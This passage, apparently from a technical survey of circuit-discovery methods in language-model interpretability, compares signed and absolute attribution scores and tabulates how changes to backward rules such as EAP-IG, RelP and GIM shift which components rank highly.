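| Add signed scores | 0 | 4 | Second |
| Add absolute scores | 6 | 4 | First |
| Take the largest absolute score | 3 | 4 | Second |

*Beyond Patching* adds absolute scores. The same choice between signed and absolute scores arises when researchers average over prompts. An edge that scores 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 3. The signed average measures whether the edge usually helps, while the absolute average measures how much it matters on a typical prompt.

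According to Seth and colleagues, Miller and colleagues found that changing only how researchers replace the activations outside the circuit in the final test can change which discovery method performs best. A ranking from a test that uses average activations may therefore not hold in a test that uses corrupted ones.

### Which components move

Few studies change a single backward rule and publish the component lists before and after, so the table combines measured changes with changes that follow from a rule's formula. Each row describes how the ranking changes relative to the clean gradient, except the last, which compares RelP with EAP-IG.

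| Change | Components that rise | Components that fall | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over blended prompts | Saturated components, such as the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP | Components with an unusually steep slope at the clean prompt | Rise measured for that edge on subject–verb agreement; fall inferred |
| Recomputing attention | Queries and keys whose patches change attention a lot | Queries and keys whose effect the clean gradient overestimates | Better ranking measured in Pythia; fall inferred |
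| Dropping layers in turn | Neurons with routes that cancel | Components that depend on many later layers | Rise measured for a few neurons; fall inferred |
| Freezing normalisation | Components that add to the residual stream in its existing direction | Components that act mainly by rescaling others | Inferred |
| Freezing attention weights | Components that act through values | Queries and keys, which score zero | Zero scores follow from the rule; rise inferred |
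| Halving gradients at products | Components that write directly to the output | Components that act through attention or gated MLPs | Inferred |
| Softening the softmax | Queries and keys at positions with redundant information | Components that act only through values | Larger gradients measured; ranking inferred |
| RelP instead of EAP-IG | Components in later layers | Components in earlier layers, and MLP blocks in Gemma-2 | Depth measured across five models; Gemma-2 result inferred from EAP-IG's very high share of MLP blocks |

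Some of these changes counteract each other when a method combines them. GIM halves the gradients of queries and keys one more time than those of values, so queries and keys rise relative to values only where softening more than doubles their gradient. GIM can therefore raise one key and lower another in the same head.
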